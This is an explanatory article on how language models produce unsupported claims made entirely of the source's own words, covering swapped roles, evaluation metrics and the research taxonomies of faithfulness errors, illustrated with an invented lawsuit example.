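# Unsupported claims built entirely from words found in the source

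## What it means for a source to support a claim

Grounded generation is the task of producing text that a given source fully supports. The source may be a document, a set of retrieved passages or a table. Large language models now do much of this work, including condensing reports, answering questions about a company's files and writing the summaries that appear above search results. Their output can read smoothly and still misstate the source, an error that researchers usually call a hallucination. Often the model has added a name or figure that is not in the source. But it can also combine the source's own words into a claim that the source does not support, and checking the output for unfamiliar names and figures cannot catch that error.

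Two tasks are common in the research. In summarisation, the model writes a shorter version of a source article. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages that look relevant to a user's question, and the model writes an answer from them. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected examples of both in *RAGTruth*. They took everyday questions from a public dataset, kept three retrieved passages for each, and prompted six language models to answer from those passages alone. They also had the models summarise news stories. Two annotators then compared each output with its source and marked the stretches of text that the source did not support. The annotators' labels matched for 91.8% of whole responses but for only 78.8% of the marked stretches, so even trained readers can disagree about exactly which words are unsupported.

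One of the questions was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the retrieved passage, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's answer recommended an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Both parts of that advice are in the passage, but the answer attaches the wrong range of weeks to the best pictures.

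Real cases carry a lot of surrounding text, so a short invented one is easier to work with. Neither the companies nor the lawsuit below exist:

> In 2024 Alder Ltd sued Birch Ltd for $5 million. The court did not order Birch to pay. Alder paid $2 million in costs.

A model could build at least three false claims from these words:

- "Birch sued Alder" swaps the two parties.
- "The court ordered Birch to pay" drops the "not".
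- "Alder sued Birch for $2 million" attaches the costs to the lawsuit.

### Judging an output claim by claim

Most summaries mix sound and unsound statements, so evaluators split them into claims, which are statements that a reader can judge as supported or unsupported by the source. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long texts, splits them into "atomic facts" that each contain one piece of information. The opening sentence about Alder and Birch contains several such facts (who sued whom, when, and for how much), and a summary can get one wrong while keeping the rest.

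A claim also has to make sense on its own before anyone can check it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old". The evaluator first uses the conversation to fill in the full claim, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The evaluator then asks whether an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the claim. The claim passes because the source puts Harrison's birth in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968, even though it never gives his age at the time. Support depends on what follows from the text. Shared wording is neither necessary nor enough, and "Birch sued Alder" fails even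 though all its words are in the source.

Evaluators differ on how to combine verdicts on individual claims into a score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports an audit of a motor-racing briefing in which six of eight claims had support and one contradicted the race data. Scored by claim, the briefing gets 75%. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) fail an entire answer about a document if it contains a single ungrounded claim. Under that rule, the same briefing would score zero. Error rates per claim and per response are therefore not directly comparable.

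A model can score well by making very few claims. *FActScore* acknowledges that stating fewer facts may raise a model's score. Cheng and colleagues therefore disqualify evasive answers. An example is a model that is asked for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and says only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

### Supported, contradicted or neither

A source may support a claim, contradict it, or leave it open. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two bad outcomes with two summaries of the same news text. According to the text, the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts it. The text also mentions that trials of COVID-19 vaccines have begun, but it doesn't mention China. A summary that says China has started such trials therefore goes beyond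 the text without contradicting it.

The scheme matches an older exercise called natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write the definitions in the notation of logic. For a document D and a sentence s:

- D supports s if D implies s (D ⊨ s).
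- D contradicts s if D implies that s is false (D ⊨ ¬s).
- Otherwise D settles nothing about s.

"The court ordered Birch to pay" plainly contradicts the invented source. "Alder has appealed" is neither supported nor contradicted. "Birch sued Alder" is harder to classify. Most readers would call it a contradiction, but nothing in the three sentences rules out a countersuit, so a literal-minded annotator could label it "neither". No careful reader would call it supported. The distinction between "supported" and everything else is therefore more reliable, and many benchmarks make only that distinction. *TRUE* (2022), which converted eleven datasets to a common format, counts both refuted and neutral claims as inconsistent with the source.

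One passage can support a claim that another refutes. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, discuss the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which refutes it. Calling a claim "supported" therefore means little without saying which text supports it.

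### Supported and true

Suppose the invented source has the year wrong and Alder really sued in 2023. A summary that dates the lawsuit to 2024, as the source does, is then false but supported, while one that gives 2023 is true but unsupported. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality". *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) calls a summary that adds correct background from elsewhere "accurate but inconsistent".

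Under the strict rule, a true statement is still an error if the source doesn't support it. *TRUE* argues that this makes the task better defined, since judgements about the world vary with the judge's knowledge and beliefs. Niu and colleagues give a more practical reason. Models often get details wrong when they supply them from memory, partly because that memory goes out of date, so applications of this kind usually instruct the model to keep to the references. When a response said without support that a restaurant takes credit cards, their annotators marked the remark as an error whether or not it was true. They also added a separate tag to details that might be true, for users who prefer a looser standard.

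Rashkin and colleagues leave the question of whether the source deserves trust to other tests. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports one such test, in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built queries from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and the AI summaries above search results did worse. A test like this checks answers against the facts, so it would penalise an accurate summary of a propaganda page, even though that summary would pass a test of support.

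Support is hard to judge when a reader needs outside knowledge to get from the source to the claim. Ding and colleagues describe an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus that mentions the green jackets he collected, and a summary that credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers would find no support for the claim. The researchers gave such sentences their own label, which applied on average to about 9% of the sentences in the models' summaries.

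Evaluators have not settled on one policy here. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering over company documents, includes a prompt that instructs a language model to mark common knowledge as supported. The same prompt gives half a point to a "partially supported" claim, one that the retrieved text has related evidence for but does not fully confirm. "Alder sued Birch for $2 million" could plausibly get that half point, because the source confirms nearly everything in it.

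Ambiguous grammar can also make it unclear whether a source supports a claim. Ding and colleagues cite a summary in which a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this only if "in 2007" refers to the protests rather than the move.

### Automatic checks and how to score them

Careful reading is slow and expensive, so researchers have built three kinds of automatic checks. An overlap check scores how many words or word sequences the output shares with the source, or how similar their word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning) are. An entailment check uses a model trained to estimate whether the source implies the claim. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether the source supports a text.

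Researchers measure how good a check is by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In an invented example, a check scores ten claims from 0 to 100, where higher means better supported. The eight supported claims score 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 80, 70 and 40, and the two unsupported ones score 75 and 45. To turn scores into verdicts, the user picks a threshold, and the check flags every claim that scores below it.

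| Threshold | Unsupported claims flagged (recall) | Supported claims passed | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 of 2 (0%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 80% | 69% |
| 78 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 80% | 87.5% |

Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that the check flags. (The word has another use in this field: in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* it stands for the share of the relevant facts that a model manages to state.) Plain accuracy, the share of all ten verdicts that are right, is the same in every row, including the row where the check catches nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

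balanced accuracy = ½ × (unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims + supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims)

A check that gives every claim the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however lopsided the data. Laban and colleagues adopted the measure because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranged from about 6% to 91%. The imbalance was more extreme in one test by Jenkins and Cardei, where 803 of the 804 claims on which they could score verdicts were supported. A program that always answered "supported" would have had an ordinary accuracy of 99.9%.

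ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. The eight supported and two unsupported claims form 16 such pairs. Seven supported claims score higher than the unsupported claim at 45, and six score higher than the one at 75, so the ranking is correct in 13 of 16 pairs, or 81%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

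*TRUE* reports ROC AUC for all the checks it compares, which is convenient because nobody has to agree on a threshold first. But in the same example, ROC AUC is 81% in every row of the table, while recall ranges from 0% to 100%. Anyone deploying the check needs a threshold, and a good ROC AUC doesn't guarantee that they have found the right one. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) gives this warning in its subtitle, *When the AUC doesn't predict Accuracy*.

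The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two LLM judges. Cheng and colleagues tested several judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. Their reported precision and recall imply that 68 of the responses were ungrounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, reached 81% plain accuracy with one prompt but caught only 10 of the 68. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a revised prompt, reached 72% and caught 46. GPT-5 has the higher balanced accuracy, at about 70% to Gemini's 57%, but its plain accuracy is lower than the 79% a judge would score by approving every response.

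## When an error counts as built from the source's own words

The three false claims about Alder and Birch go wrong in different ways, but they have two things in common: all their content words are in the source, and the source doesn't support any of them. A claim that meets both conditions is a recombination error. (The name is a working label, not an established term.) In symbols, a claim c is a recombination error relative to a source S if

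V(c) ⊆ V(S) and S ⊭ c

- V(c) is the set of content words in the claim, and V(S) is the set of content words in the source.
- ⊆ means "is contained in", so every content word of the claim must also occur in the source.
- S ⊭ c means that S does not support c.

Content words are nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, each in its dictionary form. Grammatical words such as "the", "for", "because" and "not" are left out, so a model can add or remove a "not" without leaving the source's vocabulary. If an amount of money counts as one word, the invented source has eleven content words:

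V(S) = {2024, Alder, Ltd, sue, Birch, $5 million, court, order, pay, $2 million, cost}

For "Birch sued Alder", V(c) is {Birch, sue, Alder}, and all three words are on the list. The true claim "Alder sued Birch" has the same set, because a set has no order. Both claims therefore meet the word condition, and only the support condition separates them. A program can test the word condition by looking words up in a list, but testing the support condition takes some understanding of the text.

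| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All content words are in the source | "Alder sued Birch" | "Birch sued Alder" (recombination error) |
| At least one content word is new | "Alder took Birch to court" | "Alder has appealed" |

A check that flags new words would catch "Alder has appealed". It would also flag the harmless paraphrase "Alder took Birch to court" but miss "Birch sued Alder".

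Copying longer stretches of text doesn't remove the risk. Extractive summarisers build a summary entirely from sentences or parts of sentences in the source, so their output always meets the word condition. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, show that these summaries can still misrepresent the source, although Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization*, call the approach "always factually consistent with the source document". In one example from Zhang, Wan and Bansal, an article mentions that more than 200 climbers have died trying to climb Mount Everest, and then that an Indian expedition is not the first attempt to clean up the trash there. A summariser placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which wrongly suggests that they died because of the clean-up.

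Human annotators found at least one of five kinds of problem in 30.3% of 1,600 such summaries. Most of these problems, such as a "he" with nobody to refer to, made a summary vague or slanted but not unsupported. Zhang and colleagues treat only two kinds as failures of support, and only these two are recombination errors: a pronoun or similar phrase that now refers to the wrong thing (3.9% of summaries) and a false connection between copied pieces (1.1%).

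### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Researchers usually divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. They use "intrinsic" in two different senses, so it is not simply another name for a recombination error.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define an intrinsic error as one that misrepresents information from the document, and an extrinsic error as one that adds information a reader couldn't infer from the document. In one of their examples, a model summarizing a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London called him a "former London mayoral candidate". The researchers class this as intrinsic because the article "does not confirm" it. The article doesn't rule out an earlier candidacy either, so an error can be intrinsic in this sense without contradicting the document.

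Two years later, Ji and colleagues defined an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error as one that the source neither confirms nor refutes. Later surveys, including *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), have used the same definitions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine, and a summary claiming that the FDA rejected it. The summary plainly contradicts the article, but it does so with the word "rejected", which may not appear in the article.

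The two definitions sort unsupported claims differently:

| | The claim contradicts the source | The source leaves the claim open |
|---|---|---|
| All content words are in the source | "The court ordered Birch to pay" | "The court ordered Alder to pay" |
| At least one content word is new | "Alder sued Birch for $9 million" | "Alder has appealed" |

Alder paid $2 million in costs, but the source doesn't show whether the court ordered Alder to pay. Alder might have paid under a settlement. Maynez and colleagues' definition of intrinsic errors covers roughly the top row, while Ji and colleagues' covers the left-hand column. Under both definitions, "The court ordered Birch to pay" is intrinsic and "Alder has appealed" is extrinsic, but the definitions differ on the other two claims.

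Recombination errors make up the top row, which puts them closer to the 2020 definition. The match isn't exact, because Maynez and colleagues refer to "terms or concepts" rather than words. The abridged article in their paper contains neither "former" nor "candidate", so even their own example may not be built entirely from the source's words.

Only some of the examples that Ji and colleagues give of intrinsic errors are built entirely from the source's words. In one that is, a chatbot given a text about Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal says it likes "Roger Nadal", which combines the two players' names. In one that isn't, a system describes a moderately priced hotel as having a "high" price range, though "high" is not in the source. A published rate of "intrinsic" errors in this sense therefore includes contradictions that use new words and leaves out recombination errors that do not contradict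 the source.

Some definitions would not count those omitted errors as hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that an evaluator first specify a "reference world", which for a summary is the source document. Each claim is then true, false or unknown in that world, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. "The court ordered Alder to pay" would be unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination.

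But the result depends on how the evaluator defines the world. In their summary example, Liu and colleagues add the rule that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". Taken literally, that rule would make "The court ordered Alder to pay" false, because a complete description would have included the order.

### Newer definitions

Researchers are still revising these categories. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. They call an output intrinsic if the input contradicts it or fails to support it, and extrinsic only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. In one example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the model answers that they took place in Paris. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

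Under this scheme, all four claims in the table above are intrinsic. "Alder has appealed" could also be extrinsic, because that category covers claims the input neither supports nor refutes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the scheme and classifies all of RAGTruth as an intrinsic benchmark, although RAGTruth labels contradictions and baseless additions separately. The paper acknowledges that comparing results across such benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

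Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) made the 2020 definition more precise in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*. They define an intrinsic error as one that uses expressions from the source but misdescribes how they relate to one another, which is very close to a recombination error.

They also found errors that fitted neither of the old categories, and added a third, the "paraphrase error". In one case, the source suggested that Pakistan might lose the preferential treatment it received from the United States. In the summary, this became a warning that the treatment might be revoked. The researchers consider such a shift in meaning unfaithful, but not a hallucination. It isn't a recombination error either, because it comes from the new verbs.

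Another example didn't fit any of their labels. An article described a SpaceX launch as the first time in nine years that Americans had flown into space from within the United States. The summary left out "from within the United States", which made the statement much broader. Two of the six annotators called this intrinsic, two called it extrinsic, one chose paraphrase error and one saw nothing wrong. Under the two-condition definition, it is clearly a recombination error, because the summary reuses the article's Japanese words for Americans, space and taking off, and the article doesn't support the broader statement.

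Disagreement of this kind was common. Tanaka and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators working alone reached 0.39 on whether a sentence was faithful and 0.33 on which label it should get. When they could see the others' votes and reconsider, the figures rose to 0.51 and 0.45.

### Hard cases

Comparing words by their dictionary forms removes most differences in word endings. "Alder will sue Birch" meets the word condition because "sue" and "sued" have the same dictionary form. It is a recombination error because the source reports only a past lawsuit.

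"The court ordered payment" is harder to classify. It repeats the mistake in "The court ordered Birch to pay", but "payment" has its own dictionary entry and so counts as new. A program that strips word endings could match it with "pay", although common programs of that type also match "university" with "universe". A comparison of raw strings would also treat a different spelling of the same word as new. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article describes the champion José Aldo as making the eighth "defence" of his featherweight title against the challenger Conor McGregor, and the summary uses the American spelling when it calls the fight McGregor's eighth "defense".

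Synonyms cause a bigger gap. "Birch took Alder to court" swaps the parties just as "Birch sued Alder" does, but "took" is not in the source. Ding and colleagues describe a real example, a summary of an article about a golf tournament where players hit five holes-in-one in a day, "levelling" a record from 2002. Camilo Villegas hit two of them, and the summary credited him with "tying the record" for doing so. The summary attached the record to the wrong feat, but the claim fails the word condition because it uses "tying" instead of "levelling".

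A looser definition that allowed synonyms would require someone to decide what counts as one. In an example from Tanaka and colleagues, an article was about a story trending on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, but the summary named WeChat, a messaging service. Two annotators labelled this extrinsic, two called it a paraphrase error and two accepted it. The researchers suggest that someone who doesn't know the platforms could take one name for a paraphrase of the other.

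The strict definition avoids such judgements and picks out exactly the errors that a search for new words cannot find. But it leaves out reworded versions of the same mistakes, and how many there are probably depends on how freely a model rewrites. In the Japanese dataset, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reused fewer of its sources' word pairs than the other two models did. It also had 30 sentences with paraphrase errors, while the others had 11 and 3.

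A correct calculation can introduce a new number without being an error. The two amounts in the invented source add up to $7 million, and a claim that gives this total is fully supported even though the figure doesn't appear in the source. Supported inferences are common. Ding and colleagues found that 13% of the sentences in their summaries followed from the document but contained at least one event, relation or state that it did not directly express. If a model adds up the amounts and gets $8 million, the claim is unsupported, but it isn't a recombination error because $8 million isn't in the source. A miscalculation counts as a recombination error only if the wrong result already appears in the source.

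Some recombination errors are true statements. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States, without implying that Obama holds it. A journalist who knows the background might write "President Obama". This is a recombination error because every word is in the article but the article doesn't support the statement. The statement was true at the time, though, so an editor might keep it.

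When a claim contains only one new word, it helps to ask whether the claim would still be unsupported without it. "Birch sued its rival Alder" adds the word "rival". Removing it leaves "Birch sued Alder", which is still wrong, so the sentence contains a recombination error as well as an addition. An evaluator who splits the sentence into separate claims will find both. In Ji and colleagues' example about COVID-19 vaccine trials, "China" is the only new content word. The claim would be supported without it, so the addition is the only error.

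### Why the word condition weakens as the source grows

Suppose we add a fourth sentence to the invented source: "Cedar Ltd has appealed in a separate case." The claim "Alder has appealed" is still unsupported, but the source now contains the word "appealed", so the claim becomes a recombination error. The model may have made the claim for the same reason in both cases, perhaps because appeals often follow lawsuits in its training data. We can't tell where the model got the idea from the word condition, because it describes only the finished text.

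Longer sources make such coincidences more likely because they contain more distinct words, though the number of distinct words grows more slowly than the text. By a rule of thumb called Heaps's law, that number is proportional to a power of the text's length, and for English the exponent is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, a text 100 times as long has about ten times as many distinct words.

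The number of claims that those words can form grows much faster. Two company names can form only two claims of the form "X sued Y", where X and Y are different companies. Twenty names can form 20 × 19 = 380. If a long report describes 20 different lawsuits between these companies, it supports 20 of the claims, and the other 360 are potential recombination errors.

Studies of summarisation datasets offer some evidence on how far vocabulary overlap rises with length. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced a measure called coverage:

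coverage = words in the summary that belong to sequences shared with the source ÷ all words in the summary

A shared sequence can be a single word. A ten-word summary that takes seven of its words from the source has a coverage of 0.7, and "Birch sued Alder" has a coverage of 1. Coverage is a rougher test than the word condition because it also counts grammatical words and doesn't convert words to their dictionary forms. Grusky and colleagues note its main limitation, which is that the source's words can "convey ideas not present in the article" when reordered.

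Koh and colleagues calculated average coverage for the reference summaries in ten datasets. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 in the five datasets of short documents and from 0.86 to 0.94 in the five with long ones. The long documents are scientific papers, patents, bills and government reports. The researchers attribute the higher coverage to the specialised terms in such texts, so length may not be the cause.

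A cleaner comparison keeps the summary fixed and changes only the source. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues, 2020) starts with short summaries of news events, each linked to an average of 1.2 articles, then adds related articles from a web archive to bring the average to about 235. Coverage, the share of the summary's words that appear in the source, rose as the collections grew, and the larger ones tended to contain every word of the summary.

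Some of that increase must reflect real support, since the added articles often covered the same event. But when Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues checked 350 of the added articles by hand, 18% were unrelated to the event, and words from those articles still count towards coverage.

High coverage of a long source is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The long summaries in *Multi-LexSum* (2022), a dataset of summaries of civil rights lawsuits, have a coverage of 0.94. Its creators take this as a sign that the summaries contain "fewer unsupported entities and facts" than those in datasets with lower coverage. That inference is reasonable for invented names, which would lower the figure, but not for facts in general, because the case files are long enough to contain the words for many false statements about who did what.

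One remedy is to compare the claim's words only with the passage it concerns, P. The word condition becomes V(c) ⊆ V(P), while the evaluator still judges support against the whole source. "Alder has appealed" would then fall outside the class even if the source mentioned Cedar's appeal a hundred pages later. Without this restriction, the rate of recombination errors in summaries of 400-word news stories isn't comparable with the rate in summaries of 9,000-word government reports. But someone has to choose the passage, and the narrower test would exclude an error that merges two people from different chapters.

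## Swapped roles: the right names in the wrong places

In the false claim "Birch sued Alder", the two companies have changed places. Linguists call the part that a participant plays in an event its semantic role. In a lawsuit, the agent is the party that sues and the patient is the party it sues. With the roles written out, the true claim and the false one are:

- sue(agent: Alder, patient: Birch)
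- sue(agent: Birch, patient: Alder)

English marks roles mainly through word order and small words such as "by", "from" and "to". "Birch was sued by Alder" puts Birch first, but Birch is still the one being sued. A set of content words includes neither the word order nor the small words, so swapping the roles doesn't change it.

Other relations have other roles. A flight has an origin and a destination, and a comparison has an item and the baseline it is compared with. Some relations are symmetric, so swapping the names makes no difference. If Alder met Birch, then Birch met Alder. Most relations in reports and news stories aren't symmetric.

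### Two employment laws and one threshold

One answer in RAGTruth compares two laws against discrimination, California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Yamada and Arase (2026) reprint it in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* to illustrate a detector they built. According to the retrieved passage, the ADA applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees, while the FEHA "affects more employees" and doesn't distinguish between private and public employers.

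The human annotators marked the answer's two statements about company size as a single conflict. Splitting the answer into claims separates two different problems:

| Claim in the answer | What the passage supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The FEHA applies to all employers with four to fifteen employees | That range belongs to the ADA | Unsupported, with the range attached to the wrong law |
| The ADA applies to employers with twenty or more employees | Four to fifteen employees | Unsupported, with a different number |
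| The ADA distinguishes between private and public employers, and the FEHA does not | The same | Supported |

The first claim is a recombination error because all its content words are in the passage. A law that affects more employees might also cover these employers, but that doesn't follow from the passage.

This error is only half of a swap. A full swap would also have given the FEHA's threshold to the ADA, but the passage has no figure for the FEHA. Once the model had applied the ADA's range to the FEHA, it may have needed a new number for the ADA to complete the contrast.

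That number, "twenty", does not occur in the excerpt that Yamada and Arase print from the first passage. It could come from the rest of that passage or from the other two passages the model received. If it does, the second claim is also a recombination error; otherwise it is an addition. The model could also have taken the number from its training data, though this is a guess. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide, puts the federal threshold at 20 employees for age discrimination and 15 for disability discrimination, and a model could have confused the two thresholds.

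The passage is also wrong about the law. According to the California Department of Justice, the FEHA applies to employers with at least five employees and the ADA to those with at least 15. An answer that repeated the passage accurately would have misled the user, while the misattached claim about the FEHA is nearly true. The model may have misread the passage or partly corrected it from memory, and the answer would look the same either way.

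### What PAWS measured

Swaps also cause trouble for programs that compare sentences. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with very similar wording, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" is the kind of pair they had in mind. They made the pairs from Wikipedia sentences and from questions on the website Quora, as follows:

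1. A program labelled the words and phrases in each sentence by type, such as adjective or place name.
2. It rearranged them so that each position still held a word of the right type, and used a language model to find the most natural result. "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?"
3. Annotators corrected or rejected the new sentences.
4. Five annotators judged whether each pair had the same meaning. The experiments used only pairs on which at least four of them agreed.

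Only about 3% of the original sentences produced a usable swap. Most swaps changed the meaning (88% of those from Wikipedia), so a program could have scored well by always answering "different". To balance the data, the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often reorders a sentence without changing its meaning. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". Annotators judged about 95% of these pairs to be paraphrases.

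People usually found it easy to judge whether a pair had the same meaning, but they sometimes disagreed about symmetric relations. In one pair, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the centuries. Three of the five annotators said the questions differed in meaning. The difference holds in both directions, but each question seems to call for an explanation of a different century's music.

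The leading models of the time scored below 40% on PAWS when trained only on existing datasets. One was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. After training on an earlier set of Quora question pairs, it scored over 90% on that set but only 33% on the PAWS pairs from Quora. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done almost as well.

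The earlier training data explains much of this. It contained only about 1,000 pairs with identical sets of words, and 80% of those were paraphrases, so a model could do well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning. HANS, a test set for entailment models, tests for a similar shortcut. When Zhang, Baldridge and He added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85%. A simpler model that received the words without their order failed to learn to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS, even with the new examples.

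These scores describe small classifiers from 2019, so they don't measure how often a current model swaps roles when it writes a summary. Models have since become much larger, and some now handle short, explicit pairings almost perfectly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 openly available models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens (words or fragments of words), and then asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model from 2024, was right 97.9% of the time. Fourteen of the other models, some of them much smaller and older, got between 63 and 178 of 200 trials wrong. The task is artificial and doesn't involve comparing sentences, so it can't replace a new PAWS score, but it does show that results from 2019 are a poor guide to what later models can do.

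### When a swap does no harm

Swapping two roles is harmless if something else in the claim changes to compensate. This happens in medical research, where a trial compares a treatment (the intervention) with an alternative such as a placebo (the comparator). In *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs*, Wadhwa, DeYoung and colleagues (2023) trained the language model Flan-T5-large to turn summaries of randomised trials into structured records. Each record contains the intervention, the comparator, the outcome, a quotation of the evidence, and a label for the finding: significant increase, significant decrease or no significant difference.

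About 12.3% of the model's records matched the expected intervention, comparator and outcome but had a different finding. Wadhwa and colleagues inspected these records and found two causes. In some, the model had swapped the intervention and the comparator and also reversed the finding, so the record was still correct. In others, it had worded the outcome slightly differently. For a trial of the diabetes drug canagliflozin, the reference record has a decrease in "body weight", while the model's record has an increase in "body weight reduction", which means the same thing. The researchers don't report how many records had each cause, so the 12.3% is not a rate of swaps, and many of these records may not contain real errors.

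A simple example from Wallace, in *Evaluating AI systems*, a set of slides, makes the logic easier to see. Patients who took aspirin reported significantly less pain than those who took a placebo. Let D(A, B) be the average pain in group A minus the average pain in group B. Then:

D(B, A) = −D(A, B)

If aspirin comes first, the difference is negative. If the placebo comes first, it is positive. A record is therefore right only if its finding matches the order of its two groups:

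| Intervention | Comparator | Effect on pain | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Placebo | Decrease | Yes |
| Placebo | Aspirin | Increase | Yes |
| Placebo | Aspirin | Decrease | No |
| Aspirin | Placebo | Increase | No |

Headaches lasted about equally long in both groups. The finding for headache duration is "no significant difference", which stays true if the groups are swapped.

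A writer turning the second row into prose can accurately say "the placebo group reported more pain than the aspirin group," but "the placebo increased pain" could suggest that the placebo made people worse.

A check for new words would pass the false sentence "Patients receiving placebo experienced significantly lower pain compared to those receiving aspirin" but flag the correct version, which needs a new word such as "higher".

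### Copying and combining sentences

A language model writes one token at a time, and it can choose a word from the source but put it in the wrong role. Some older summarisers had an explicit copying mechanism. At each step, the pointer-generator network of 2017 could either produce a word from its general vocabulary or copy one from the article. Copying reduces the risk of inventing a name, but if a summary already begins "Birch sued", copying "Alder" completes a false statement. Current models can repeat source words without a separate copying mechanism, and they have the same problem.

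The risk seems to increase when a model combines information from two sentences, a process researchers call sentence fusion. A model could fuse two facts about the invented lawsuit into "Birch, which Alder sued for $5 million, paid $2 million in costs". All the content words are in the source, but Alder paid the costs. To fuse the sentences correctly, the model has to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020), as its title suggests, treats these links as central to the task.

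Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, studied fused sentences from five summarisers of the time, along with some from human-written summaries. An average of four assessors read each sentence with the news article behind it. They judged that 38.3% of the machine-written sentences introduced incorrect facts. The result depended heavily on how the summariser had merged the material:

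| Method of merging | Share of sentences faithful to the article |
|---|---|
| Joining two parts of similar length | 82.6% |
| Joining a longer part to a shorter one | 69.4% |
| Replacing a pronoun or description with one from the other sentence | 53.1% |
| Any other method | 25.2% |

Replacement involves deciding that two expressions refer to the same person or thing, so a mistake can easily put someone in the wrong role. But the assessors counted all incorrect facts, including invented ones, and the study gives no separate figure for swaps.

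The comparison between methods is also observational. Sentences that required complicated merging may have covered harder material, which could explain some of the difference. The assessors often disagreed, and called only 88.4% of the human-written sentences faithful. Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that one summariser, Bottom-Up, made many mistakes because it selected words to copy without checking whether they belonged together. Its fused sentences were faithful 56.9% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the pointer-generator network it was based on. Their explanation fits these figures, but the researchers didn't test it by changing only the selection step.

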